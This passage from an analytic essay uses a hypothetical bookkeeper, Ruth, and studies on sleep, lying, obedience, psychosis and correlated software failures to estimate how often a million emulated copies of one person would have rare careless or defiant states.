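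On the other hand, an average effect can hide strong effects on individuals. Suppose a public correction lowers Ruth's conscientiousness by two points but raises a colleague's by two, because he wants to prove the supervisor wrong. The average effect is zero, although both of them change a lot. Measured situations explain only a small share of the variation partly because researchers estimate how a situation affects people in general, and not how it affects a particular person such as Ruth, which is what her employer would need to know.

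### Sleep, fatigue and boredom

Other causes are present in the person before the situation arises. Sleep loss is the clearest example, because researchers can impose it. In an experiment published in 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues gave healthy adults eight, six or four hours in bed for 14 nights, and kept another group awake for three nights. Participants repeatedly took a test in which they had to respond as soon as a signal appeared, and the researchers counted lapses, which were responses that took longer than half a second. Lapses accumulated day after day in the groups with six and four hours. By the end, these groups performed as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then hardly changed, although their performance kept getting worse.

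This is a problem for studies that rely on self-ratings. After a week of short nights, Ruth might make more mistakes and still give herself her usual 5. Her work could be careless because her attention lapsed or because she decided a wrong figure wasn't worth fixing, and she would be aware only of the decision. Van Dongen's experiment is strong evidence that short sleep causes lapses of attention, but it does not show that tired people choose to neglect their work.

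Alertness also rises and falls over the day with the body's clock, even in people who have slept well. Boredom depends more on the task and takes time to build up. Gallagher found something similar for effort in a study described below, when he looked at the half of his participants' reports in which they behaved least like they usually did. Each additional ten minutes of the activity went with a rise of 0.12 points in how effortful it felt on a seven-point scale, or about 0.7 points between the shortest and longest activities on his form.

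A copy would also tire as it runs if the emulation includes whatever makes people tired. A copy that starts from a rested saved state and stops after an hour would not get as tired as someone finishing a long reconciliation. But if the state was saved during a person's second week of short nights, every copy would start with that sleep debt, possibly without feeling it.

### The effort of acting out of character

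People may slip back into their habits because acting against them is tiring. Gallagher tested the idea that behavior far from a person's usual level takes more effort. In his first study, 43 students at Duke University reported on their behavior up to five times a day for a week. For each report, he added up how far the student was from their own average on each of the five traits. He counted an activity as a habit if the student did it almost every day, usually in the same place.

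Unusual behavior felt slightly more effortful when it wasn't a habit. Each extra point of distance from a student's usual behavior went with .13 more points of effort. For an activity to feel one point harder, a student would have had to differ from their average by more than a point and a half on all five traits at once. When the behavior was habitual, distance made no clear difference. So a naturally untidy clerk who has reconciled the same account every morning for years may find it no strain.

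The idea does not explain Ruth's careless afternoon very well, because she normally works carefully. If anything, it predicts that carelessness would take her more effort. Gallagher found some support for this, since distance from a person's average was clearly linked to effort only when the behavior was below that average. He proposed that the effort of unusual behavior is one reason people return to their average, and this would help keep a conscientious worker conscientious. The risk would be greater with a careless template whose copies had to work carefully all day.

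Gallagher did not find the effect in his second study. He told students in a laboratory to act with different levels of conscientiousness, then watched how they behaved on other tasks. They mostly did not rate acting out of character as more effortful, and it did not change what they did next. However, the students mostly failed to vary their conscientiousness as instructed, so the experiment hardly tested the idea.

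*Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states* (Leikas, 2025) studied prompted behavior in daily life with 74 people recruited through Finnish universities. For four days they reported on their behavior and feelings as usual. The next week, a text message each morning asked them to do something kind, compassionate or unselfish, and in the third week something responsible and careful. People higher in trait agreeableness felt better and less stressed after a kind act than less agreeable people did. Conscientiousness showed no such difference, and doing something responsible did not seem to worsen mood, stress or tiredness more for people low in the trait.

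That is mildly good news for an employer, but participants did only one responsible act a day. Someone might happily renew their insurance because of a text message and still come to hate eight hours of invoices. The study also had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a fairly small difference between people high and low in a trait. And many participants did the day's task before the first questionnaire, so Leikas had to compare their later reports with those from the first week, when other things in their lives may have been different. The result for agreeableness is at least as relevant to copied workers. If disagreeable people find kindness less rewarding, a day of enforced politeness might leave them in a worse mood, though it is a guess that this would ever lead to defiance.

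### Dividing the variance

The within-person variance can be split into three parts:

within-person variance = situation + inner condition + unexplained remainder

The split is only approximate, because the parts overlap. Ruth's bad night made the supervisor's remark feel worse, and both contributed to the 2 that followed.

The best available estimate of the situation's effect is that each perceived feature accounts for 1 to 9 percent of the variation. This is probably too low for any one person, because it leaves out if-then patterns that differ between people, but it may also be too high, because mood can color the ratings. There is no good figure for how much of the variation in conscientiousness comes from inner conditions. Van Dongen's experiment imposed more sleep loss than most people have in an ordinary fortnight, so it shows how much harm short sleep can do, not how much of an ordinary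 worker's variation it causes. In Gallagher's first study, habit and distance from the usual self accounted for 15 percent of the within-person variance in effort, and the activity's length and physical exertion accounted for another 20 percent. But effort is not the same as care, since a person can work hard and still do the work badly.

The remainder contains causes that nobody measured, any randomness in the brain, and rating error. Only rating error has a reasonable estimate. Leikas measured momentary conscientiousness by asking how responsible, productive and sloppy people had been, and the reliability of within-person changes was between .65 and .71. So 29 to 35 percent of the measured variance was noise, more than in the mood ratings discussed earlier. But some of that noise may be real behavior. If Ruth rushes through forty invoices without checking them, she has been both productive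 and sloppy, and a method that assumes those answers move in opposite directions will count her accurate report as error.

Roughly 30 percent of Ruth's variance is rating error, and two separate medium-sized correlations with the situation explain another 18 percent. The remaining 52 percent comes from inner conditions, situational causes that the ratings missed, and neural randomness. Nobody knows how to divide it further, which matters because each of these causes would make copies differ in a different way.

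| Source of Ruth's variation | What would make two of her copies differ |
|---|---|
| Situation | Different inputs |
| Inner condition | Different saved states, or different experiences since they started |
| Unmeasured causes | Either of the above |
| Neural randomness | Different random numbers in the software |
| Rating error | Nothing, since it affects her ratings and not her behavior |

Neurons do not respond in exactly the same way each time they receive the same input. It is not known how often this determines whether someone checks an invoice or lets it go. Much of the randomness may average out over millions of cells, or a small fluctuation may occasionally tip a close decision. No experiment on the living Ruth could settle this, because she can't have the same afternoon twice. With an emulation of her, an experimenter could start one saved state a thousand times, supply the same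 invoices and the same remark at two o'clock, change only the random numbers, and count how often 5,940 went into the ledger. But the answer would depend on how much randomness the emulation's builders had put in, so they would first have to measure the randomness in a real brain.

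## How rare undiligent and defiant states are in one person

Ruth can sleep badly, face a dull ledger and an unfair supervisor, rate herself a 2 for the hour, and still do no more than sigh. The second premise is that some rare undiligent or defiant states lead to acts, so a state like hers isn't enough to support it.

### Low ratings, acts and breakdowns

"A rare bad moment" could mean a low rating on an ordinary scale. It could also mean an act with consequences, such as skipping a check, refusing an instruction or sabotaging the accounts. Or it could mean a state outside the person's normal range, such as a psychotic episode, in which someone loses touch with reality and may hear voices or believe that colleagues are plotting against them.

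Any of these can happen without the others. If none of the invoices contains an error during Ruth's worst hour, her carelessness does no harm. A clerk who is hiding a theft may have to be more careful that afternoon than at any other time that year. A psychotic bookkeeper who has sat up all night searching invoices for coded messages might well rate herself a 7.

For lapses that do begin with a low state, the rate is a product:

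rate of acts = share of hours in the low state × chance of the act in such an hour

If Ruth is at 2 or below in 1 hour in 50, and lets a wrong figure stand in 1 in 40 of those hours, both happen in 1 hour in 2,000. With enough reports, experience sampling can estimate how often she is at 2 or below. It can't show how often she then lets a wrong figure stand, which might be never, so someone has to count those acts directly.

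### Misconduct at work

Organizational psychologists do count some acts, which they call counterproductive work behavior. In *Bad today but not tomorrow*, Aw and Ilies define this as behavior that violates an organization's norms and threatens the well-being of the organization or its members. Examples include theft, bullying and idle browsing on the office computer.

The same employee behaves more counterproductively on some days than on others. Dalal (2003), in *Meta-Analytic and Experience Sampling Investigations Into the Structure of Work Behaviors*, found that counterproductive behavior is not simply the opposite of helpful behavior. In two later experience-sampling studies, Dalal and colleagues found that both varied considerably within a person. The two were also independent of each other within a person, except when both were directed at the organization rather than at a supervisor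 or coworkers. An employee who helps a trainee in the morning may therefore still be rude to her supervisor in the afternoon. *Affective Shifts Outside Work* reports that, on one scale of harmful behavior toward other people, 38 percent of the variance was within people and 62 percent was between them.

The acts in these studies are mostly mild. *Within-Person Dynamics of Job Boredom and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Kim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 120 American employees twice a day for ten workdays. They answered yes or no to two items about the previous two hours, one on whether they had worked less well than they could and the other on whether they had done things that had nothing to do with their job. Most people would probably have to answer yes to at least one of them by midday. The study does not give a usable base rate, because it describes yes as 1 and no as 0 but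 reports a starting average of 1.17. The rate of yes answers would be 17 percent if they were stored as 1 and 2, or about 58 percent if the two items were added together.

Slacking does not have to come from a bad mood either. In *Experience sampling mood and its correlates at work*, Miner, Glomb and Hulin (2005) signaled 41 employees four times a workday and found that they were in better moods while withdrawing from work, for example by taking a break or chatting, than while working.

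The premise therefore holds for small lapses, which can be observed without a million copies. It is harder to check for serious acts, because diary studies are poorly suited to finding them. Kim and colleagues took their two items from a six-item scale because those two seemed likely to vary more during a typical workday. That choice was sensible, since nearly everyone asked about embezzlement would answer "no" on all ten days, and anyone who had embezzled would have good reason not to admit it.

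### Prolific liars and bad lie days

Lies are easier to count than sabotage, and they are acts rather than moods. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent reported none, and 5 percent of the sample accounted for almost half of all the lies reported. A one-day survey can't show whether the same fifty people lie heavily every day or everyone does so about once in three weeks. An employer choosing a template could avoid the heavy liars in the first case but would have no better candidate to choose in the second.

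Kim Serota, Timothy Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan asked 632 people to record their lies every day for 91 days. The participants reported more than 116,000 lies, or about two per person per day if everyone reported every day. According to UAB News (2021), about three-quarters of them consistently told between zero and two lies a day. About 6 percent averaged more than six, and the top 1 percent told more than fifteen, "day in day out." Stable differences between people accounted for about 58 percent of the variance in lying, and day-to-day changes within each person accounted for the other 42 percent.

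That 42 percent is a share of variance, and prolific liars probably account for much of it, so it doesn't measure how often honest people have dishonest days. If a person's lies occur at random and at a steady rate, the variance of their daily count equals its average. Someone who averages 16 lies a day then contributes sixteen times as much day-to-day variance as someone who averages one. The diary therefore gives an employer good reason to avoid prolific liars, but much less information about how bad an honest person's worst day is.

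Almost 90 percent of the lies were white lies. Falsely telling a colleague that you like her haircut is poor evidence that you would be willing to falsify accounts. Levine also thinks people mostly lie when they have a reason, and that how honest they are on a given day depends largely on the demands of that day's communication. The same person may tell three lies at a wedding and none during a week at work.

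### Refusing orders

No study seems to have counted how often each person refuses instructions in an ordinary job. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which an experimenter orders a volunteer dozens of times to give someone a mildly painful electric shock, so the same person can obey one order and refuse the next.

Caspar (2021) reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of about 800 volunteers in her earlier studies had disobeyed. Of those, 21 refused to give shocks, three always pressed the opposite button, and three gave shocks when she told them not to. She then redesigned the task to get more disobedience. Pairs of volunteers took turns giving and receiving real shocks, and heard 64 orders to shock and 32 orders not to. This time, 108 of about 180 volunteers said they had deliberately disobeyed.

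Small changes in the task roughly halved the share of orders to shock that volunteers refused. They refused 20 percent when Caspar gave a scientific reason for the orders and 43 percent when she gave none. They refused 25 percent when each shock earned them five cents and 45 percent when it earned them nothing.

Her figures also allow a rough split between people and moments. In the four versions of the task that included a period of free choice, 120 volunteers obeyed an average of 68 percent of the orders to shock, with a standard deviation across volunteers of 41 percentage points. If every volunteer had either always obeyed or always refused, the standard deviation would have been

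√(68 × 32) ≈ 47

The actual figure is only a little lower. Squaring the ratio of 41 to 47 attributes about 78 percent of the variance to differences between people and leaves about 22 percent within them, much less than for ordinary states. Each volunteer did only one version of the task, so part of the difference between people comes from the version they were given. Still, most of these refusals look more like a person's settled policy than a passing mood.

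People can also refuse selectively. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, gave 53 Belgian officer cadets two sessions of 80 orders to shock and 40 orders not to. The "victim" was an actor, and the shocks were harmless. Every cadet refused at least one order to shock. In each session, more than 60 percent refused at least a tenth of these orders, but only six cadets refused more than 90 percent overall. Each shock earned five cents for a charity, so a cadet might have sent some and withheld others as a compromise, rather than because of changing moods.

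The experimenter told the cadets that they were "not obliged to follow" instructions, so they knew they could refuse. Tricoche and colleagues added this statement after none of the pilot participants disobeyed. A pilot participant's perfect obedience therefore does not show what the same person might have done after hearing it, which is a reason not to treat the rate of defiance as a fixed property of a person.

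These experiments give limited support to the part of the premise about defiance. Ordinary people, including those training for a career of obedience, will refuse an order under some conditions. But they were refusing to hurt someone, which most employers would welcome. The volunteers who gave shocks against orders come closer to what an employer fears. Three of Caspar's earlier 800 volunteers did this, as did five of the 56 civilians whom Tricoche and colleagues compared with the cadets, but none of the cadets did. All of this behavior is still very different from that of a bookkeeper who one day decides to wreck the ledger.

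### First psychotic episodes

Breakdowns are easier to count because doctors record them, although the records describe populations rather than individuals. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* found 31.2 new cases per 100,000 person-years in eastern England, or one for about every 3,200 years of life. At 16 waking hours a day, that is one in nearly 19 million waking hours.

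The rate depends on who is in the population. In south-east London it was about twice as high, at 63.1 per 100,000 person-years, according to *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups*, up from 49.4 there roughly ten years earlier. Among 1,400 former child and adolescent psychiatric patients, *The occurrence and nature of early signs of schizophrenia* estimated 171 per 100,000. The rate also depends on age. In eastern England the median age at first contact with services was 23.8, and half of the patients were between about 20 and 28.

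If Ruth is fifty and has never been ill, her risk may be well below any of these figures. A population rate of 1 in 3,200 a year could mean that everyone runs that risk, or that one person in a hundred runs a yearly risk of 1 in 32 and everyone else runs none. The rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, just as the one-day survey of lies could not separate prolific liars from bad days. An emulation would also live in conditions that nobody in East Anglia has experienced, so even a perfect estimate for Ruth might not apply to it.

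These figures also count first episodes, not the hours spent in them. An episode lasts much longer than an hour, so a single one could put Ruth outside her normal range for weeks.

### The shape of the tail

Evidence on rare acts is scarce, and a person's average and standard deviation are not enough to estimate how often such acts occur. If Ruth's ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a normal curve (the symmetrical bell) gives a frequency for any level of care, however low, but many other curves have the same average and standard deviation and can give different frequencies.

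The table compares four of them on an imaginary scale of care, finer than the one from 1 to 7 and with no floor. A level of 2 is three standard deviations below Ruth's average, and 0 is five below. The heavy-tailed curve is Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. It is symmetrical but has more hours far from the average than the normal curve. The two skewed curves are exponential. One has no values above 6 and trails off toward carelessness, and the other has none below 4 and trails off toward extreme care.

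| Curve with average 5 and standard deviation 1 | Hours at 2 or below | Hours at 0 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 740 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Heavy-tailed | 1 in 144 | 1 in 618 |
| Skewed toward carelessness | 1 in 55 | 1 in 403 |
| Skewed toward care | Never | Never |

At five standard deviations, the probabilities from the normal and heavy-tailed curves differ by a factor of more than 5,000. A few weeks of ratings might rule out the more lopsided curves, since they also differ in the middle. But seventy ratings can't show which curve is right at a level that Ruth reaches once in several hundred hours, let alone once in several million.

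The average and standard deviation do set a limit. For any curve at all, the share of hours at least *k* standard deviations below the average is no more than

1 / (1 + *k*²)

For *k* = 3 this is 1 in 10. Ruth would reach the limit if she spent one hour in ten at 2 and the rest at 5⅓. So on these two numbers alone, the share of her hours at 2 or below could be anything from zero to a tenth.

Rare states may also have causes that play no part in ordinary ones. Suppose that Ruth's hours follow a normal curve, except that in 1 hour in 2,000 she drops to 0 for some unrelated reason. Her standard deviation would rise from 1 to about 1.006, which no researcher would notice. The normal curve would still fit nearly all of her hours, but it would underestimate the frequency of the worst ones by a factor of more than 1,700. Psychotic episodes are probably like this, so day-to-day variation in a person's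 tidiness would be a poor basis for estimating how often they become psychotic.

### What rating error does to the tail

Rating error makes the extrapolation worse. Suppose that only 60 percent of the measured variance in Ruth's ratings is real. That is a little below the reliability of momentary conscientiousness in Leikas's study, but close to a rough estimate from other data. *What Predicts Within-Variance After Correcting for Measurement Error?* (2025) reanalyzed the data from *What Predicts Within-Person Variance in Applied Psychology Constructs?* and found that correcting for error lowered the average within-person share of variance from 52 percent to 41 percent. If the correction removed error only from the within-person part, that part shrank from 52 to about 33 percent of the original total, while the between-person part stayed at 48 percent. In that case, about 64 percent of the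 measured within-person variance was real.

With 60 percent, the real standard deviation is √0.6, or about 0.775 of the measured one. A level of care that lies three measured standard deviations below Ruth's average is therefore further out on the real curve:

3 / 0.775 = 3.87 real standard deviations

The correction narrows the spread by less than a quarter, but on a normal curve it reduces the frequency of such hours from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 18,600, making them 25 times rarer. Hours at five measured standard deviations become about 5,000 times rarer.

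The effect of the correction depends on the curve. On the heavy-tailed curve from the table, it changes the frequency at three measured standard deviations only from 1 in 144 to 1 in 296. An analyst who wrongly assumed a normal curve would badly misjudge both the rate and how much the noise affects it.

An employer also cannot measure how rare Ruth's terrible hours are by simply counting her low ratings. If both the real variation and the error follow normal curves, an hour that Ruth rates three points below her average was probably only about 1.8 points below it, because the lowest ratings tend to include downward error. Slips can also outnumber the real cases. If Ruth taps the wrong number once in 1,000 ratings, and the slip always records a very low score, then hours that really were terrible, which occur once in 18,600, would account for only about one in twenty of the terrible scores.

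### A spotless record

The alternative to extrapolation is to look at a person's history. Suppose that Ruth has never once done the thing an employer is worried about. If she has lived through *n* hours, and each carries the same independent chance *p* of the event, the probability of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which this probability falls to 5 percent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

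*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, they can say with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. The 95 percent describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not the chance that Ruth's rate is below this particular limit. That chance would also depend on what one believed about her beforehand.

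Fifty years of 16 waking hours a day comes to 292,000 hours. Even if Ruth has never had a defiant hour, her rate could still be as high as 3 in 292,000, or about 1 in 100,000. An employer who has watched her for a working year of 2,000 hours without seeing one can exclude only rates above about 1 in 670. After a trial week of 40 hours, the employer could exclude only rates above about 1 in 13.

Ruth's rate may be far below these limits, or zero, so they shouldn't be read as estimates. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, gives an average of 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1 in 292,000 for the fifty years. That answer depends partly on the starting assumption, and someone who started by thinking that most people never do such things would get a lower one.

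One lifetime is too short to show even that Ruth is as safe as the average person. Fifty years without a psychotic episode puts an upper limit of about 3 in 50 on her yearly rate, which is roughly 190 times the rate in eastern England. Researchers can estimate much lower rates by pooling the records of thousands of people, but those estimates are averages for the group.

The rule also assumes that hours are independent, but good and bad hours cluster. Kim and colleagues found that more boredom on one day went with a rise in counterproductive behavior on the next, and that more of the behavior went with a rise in boredom. If all the hours of a day were good or bad together, fifty years would contain 18,250 trials instead of 292,000. The limit would then be about 1 day in 6,100, so the share of bad hours could be sixteen times as large as the simple calculation allows. Grief or a failing marriage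 can last for months, so fifty years contain few independent trials of those.

A record can also look spotless because nobody noticed the lapses. People would probably remember if Ruth had deleted the ledger, but even she might not remember letting a wrong figure stand in 2009. If only one such lapse in ten is ever noticed, the upper limit on how often they happen rises tenfold, to about 1 in 10,000.

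The record also covers only situations Ruth has met. If nobody has ever told her to backdate a contract, *n* is zero for that instruction, however old she is.

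## What a million copies would show

If premise 3 is true, copies of Ruth vary at any one moment exactly as she varies over her life. A million copies working for one hour would then live through a million of her waking hours. Fifty years contain 292,000 waking hours, so in that one hour the copies would live through about 3.4 times as many as she does in fifty years.

### Counting independent copies

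If each copy has the same chance *p* of being in some state, the average number of copies in that state is *p* times the number of copies. A state that takes up one of Ruth's 5,840 waking hours a year would therefore be present at any time in about

1,000,000 / 5,840 ≈ 171 copies

The earlier figure of 500 was higher because it counted one bad hour in 2,000 working hours. If the copies are independent, the number in that state stays close to its average of 171. The standard deviation is about 13, the square root of the average, so in about 19 hours out of 20 an employer would have between 145 and 197 such copies.

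A workforce of 100 copies would include one in that state only about once every 58 hours. The rule of three can also be used in reverse to show that about 3/*p* copies, or 17,500, would give a 95 percent chance that at least one is in the state at a given moment. If Ruth enters a state for one hour in fifty years, an average of 3.4 of her million copies would be in it at any time, and at least one would be in it during about 97 percent of hours.

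These calculations require Ruth's own rate, which may be far from the population average. At the rate of first psychotic episodes in eastern England, a million different people would have about one every 19 hours. A million copies of Ruth who lived long enough to fall ill might have none, or about five every hour if her yearly risk were 1 in 32.

### More bad hours and worse ones

On a normal curve, a million copies of Ruth are unlikely to include one far worse than she has ever been. About 1,350 of them would be more than three standard deviations below her average, and the worst would typically be about 4.8 below it. Ruth herself would typically fall 4.6 standard deviations below her average in the worst hour of fifty years.

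The table gives these figures for the other curves from earlier, which all have the same average and standard deviation as the normal curve. The last two columns are medians, measured in standard deviations below Ruth's average.

| Curve | Copies at least 3 standard deviations below average | Worst of a million copies in one hour | Ruth's worst hour in fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,350 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
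| Heavy-tailed | 6,900 | 67 | 45 |
| Skewed toward carelessness | 18,300 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| Skewed toward care | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The heavy-tailed curve can't be right at its far low end. A copy 67 standard deviations below average would score −62 on a scale where Ruth averages 5, and it is hard to imagine a bookkeeper behaving in a way that matches that score. But even on this curve, the worst copy is only 1.5 times as far from her average as Ruth's own worst hour. The severity of the worst state depends much more on the shape of her distribution than on running a million copies for an hour, which mainly increases the number of bad states at any one time.

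The copies would reach more extreme states the longer they worked. In a working year of 2,000 hours, a million copies work two billion hours, or about 6,850 fifty-year spans. Under the normal curve, the worst of those hours would typically be 6.2 standard deviations below average. Rare states may also have a separate cause, as in the earlier example where Ruth dropped to 0 in 1 hour in 2,000. About 500 copies would then be at 0 at any given time, whereas under the normal curve there would usually be none.

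The job determines whether an employer should worry more about the number of bad copies or about the worst one. Unchecked invoices do harm in proportion to their number, so 1,350 careless copies matter more than one extremely careless copy. But if every copy can empty the company's bank account, the worst one matters most.

### One person's hours and a million copies at one moment

Ruth's hours include Monday mornings, the end of the financial year and the week her mother was in hospital. A million copies running at one moment lack this variety unless their operator provides it. Suppose Ruth's one bad hour in 2,000 is always the last hour of an eight-hour day. If the copies start work at staggered times, about 500 will be having that hour at any moment. If they all start at nine, none will have it in the first seven hours, and about 4,000 will have it in the eighth.

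Copies that start from one saved state have even less variety, because they all begin at the same point in Ruth's distribution. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) simulated a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons. They saved the circuit's complete state and resumed it twice, changing only the random numbers that represented biological noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed between the two runs by more than half as much as between unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the two runs were no more alike than unrelated runs.

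The researchers then fixed the random numbers and added a single extra spike, or electrical pulse, to one neuron. The runs still drifted apart, but more slowly. Noise at the synapses, the connections where one neuron signals to another, had accounted for most of the speed of the drift in the original test. If an emulation included this noise, its copies' neurons would therefore fall out of step almost at once.

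But the copies could still behave alike. In the same simulation, most neurons' spike counts varied less than they would have if the neurons had fired at random. When Nolte and colleagues fed the same recorded whisker signals into separate runs, the runs became more alike, and the circuit's overall activity looked almost identical across them. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* calls this combination of irregular firing and consistent responses a "variability paradox." Two copies of Ruth could have quite different patterns of spikes half a second after starting and still both query the same invoice.

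Moods probably diverge much more slowly than voltages. Suppose Ruth's mood moves a tenth of the way back to her average every hour, while new events keep its overall standard deviation at 1. A million copies start from a moment when she was at her average of 5, and then each has its own experiences. On a normal curve, almost certainly none would be at 2 or below after one hour. About 35 would be there after four hours and about 440 after eight, still far fewer than the 1,350 expected from copies spread over her whole range. If the copies had started from a moment when she was at 2, they would average 2.3 an hour later.

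The rate of fading is invented, but the example shows that running time strongly affects how far the copies' moods diverge. If Ruth's moods change slowly, copies that ran for only one of Hanson's hour-long tasks would mostly still share their starting mood.

Copies with the same random numbers and the same inputs would always behave identically. If Ruth lapses on one set of inputs in 10,000, an average of 100 copies would still lapse per hour, but in any particular hour either none or all million would.

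### Partly independent copies

Most real workforces of copies would fall somewhere between complete independence and complete agreement. Let *N* be the number of copies, *p* the chance that a given copy lapses in a given hour, and *r* the correlation between two copies' lapses. The correlation is 0 if one copy's lapse gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always lapse together. For simplicity, assume *r* is the same for every pair.

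Each copy adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total number of lapses. Each copy also has *N* − 1 others to be correlated with, and each of those adds *rp*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is therefore

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

If each of a million copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lapse each hour, the average is 100 lapses an hour whatever *r* is, but the standard deviation depends very strongly on *r*.

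| Correlation between copies | Average number of lapses in an hour | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in two copies, since knowing that one had lapsed would raise the other's chance of lapsing only to about 1 in 100. Across a million copies, the same correlation makes the standard deviation of the number of lapses a hundred times larger than if the copies were independent, because each copy is correlated with 999,999 others.

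The standard deviation still doesn't show how the lapses are spread over time. Suppose that in one workforce of a million copies, something gives each copy a 1 in 100 chance of lapsing during one hour out of 100. About 10,000 copies would lapse in that hour and none in the other 99. In a second workforce, about 99 copies lapse independently in every ordinary hour, but in one hour out of a million all the copies lapse together. Both workforces average about 100 lapses an hour, with a correlation between copies of about 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 1,000.

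The occasional bad hour would show up within a few weeks of nonstop running. But a million hours is 114 years, and in the meantime the employer of the other workforce would see about 99 lapses an hour, give or take ten, as if the copies were independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, make a similar objection to software that relies on several separately written programs. They argue that when failures have to be extremely rare, experiments cannot justify assuming that the programs fail independently.

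### Shared triggers

Ruth's if-then patterns are an obvious source of correlation between her copies' behavior. In an office of different people, reactions to a public correction partly cancel out, but a million Ruths given the same correction all react in the same direction.

A trigger shared by every copy can make rare states much more common, even if it doesn't upset any copy very much. Suppose that an irritating instruction lowers every copy's conscientiousness by one point for an hour. If scores follow a normal curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the number of copies at 2 or below would rise from 1,350 to about 22,750. A drop of two points would raise it to about 159,000. The typical copy would still be at 3 or 4, so a manager who looked at a few of them might think they were only working a little less carefully than usual.

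Some triggers would be hard to guess. One child at the summer camp hit out after being praised. An employer who copied an adult with the same tendency and thanked every copy would provoke aggression without expecting it.

Honey bees have a milder form of this problem. Workers fan the hive when it gets too warm, and their genes affect the temperature at which each one starts. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) compared colonies whose workers had several fathers with colonies whose workers all had the same one. Nest temperatures tended to be more stable in the mixed colonies, partly because the workers' different thresholds kept the whole colony from overreacting. According to Discover, a colony with little genetic diversity risks having either none of its workers respond or all of them. *Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature*, by Graham,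 Myerscough and Jones, describes simulations that produced patterns very similar to those in real colonies.

The bees in single-father colonies are sisters, so they still differ from one another more than copies would at the start. But a bee's response to heat is much simpler than Ruth's response to a remark. Her response depends on what has already happened to her that day, so two copies of her who have had different mornings may react differently to the same remark.

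Copies that talk to one another can also spread a state after the original trigger has gone. Suppose that each defiant copy persuades an average of *R* others before it calms down. If *R* is less than 1, each copy that becomes defiant on its own leads to a total of

1 / (1 − *R*)

defiant copies, including itself. With *R* = 0.5, 100 spontaneous cases become 200, and with *R* = 0.9 they become 1,000. If *R* is above 1, defiance can keep spreading until it runs short of copies to persuade. In a simple model where the copies mix at random and each can be persuaded only once, an *R* of 1.5 would eventually bring in about 58 percent of them.

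Ordinary colleagues persuade each other too, but their objections and grievances differ. An argument that convinces one Ruth has a good chance of convincing the next. A calm Ruth might also know exactly how to settle an angry one, so letting them talk could reduce the number of defiant copies.

### Programs that failed together

Installing a second pump is a good safeguard because two identical pumps rarely wear out in the same hour. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy does not automatically work for software, whose faults come from its design. Ruth has both kinds of fault. Her attention may wander at a different moment in each copy, but if she misunderstands a tax rule, every copy does too.

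N-version programming is meant to protect software against design faults. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system accepts the majority answer. The calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in a 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

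Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and each got a different set so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. Each case required 241 true-or-false results, and a program failed a case if any of its results differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

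Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave completely correct results on more than 99 percent of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases, but this happened in 1,255. At least three programs failed in 704 of those cases, though fewer than one such case would be expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

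A program that is usually right can still be a poor check on another program if both fail on the same cases. In one pair, a program from Irvine failed on 97 of the million cases, and a program from Virginia failed on 2,297. The Virginia program was right about 99.8 percent of the time, but it failed on 94 of the 97 cases that the Irvine program got wrong. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same case.

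This is one of the worst pairs, and many other pairs never failed on the same case. Two programs that failed on the same case could also have got different results wrong among the 241, and comparing their answers would then have revealed a problem. The experiment counted how often the programs failed together but did not measure how often a comparison would have missed the failure.

Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared failures to misunderstandings that students had in common. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle between them, which should be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. This made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. Other shared mistakes caused fewer shared failures. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of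 two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on only eight cases.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the experiment had tested only one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. The original paper had already said that its result might not extend to other programs and didn't mean the method never works.

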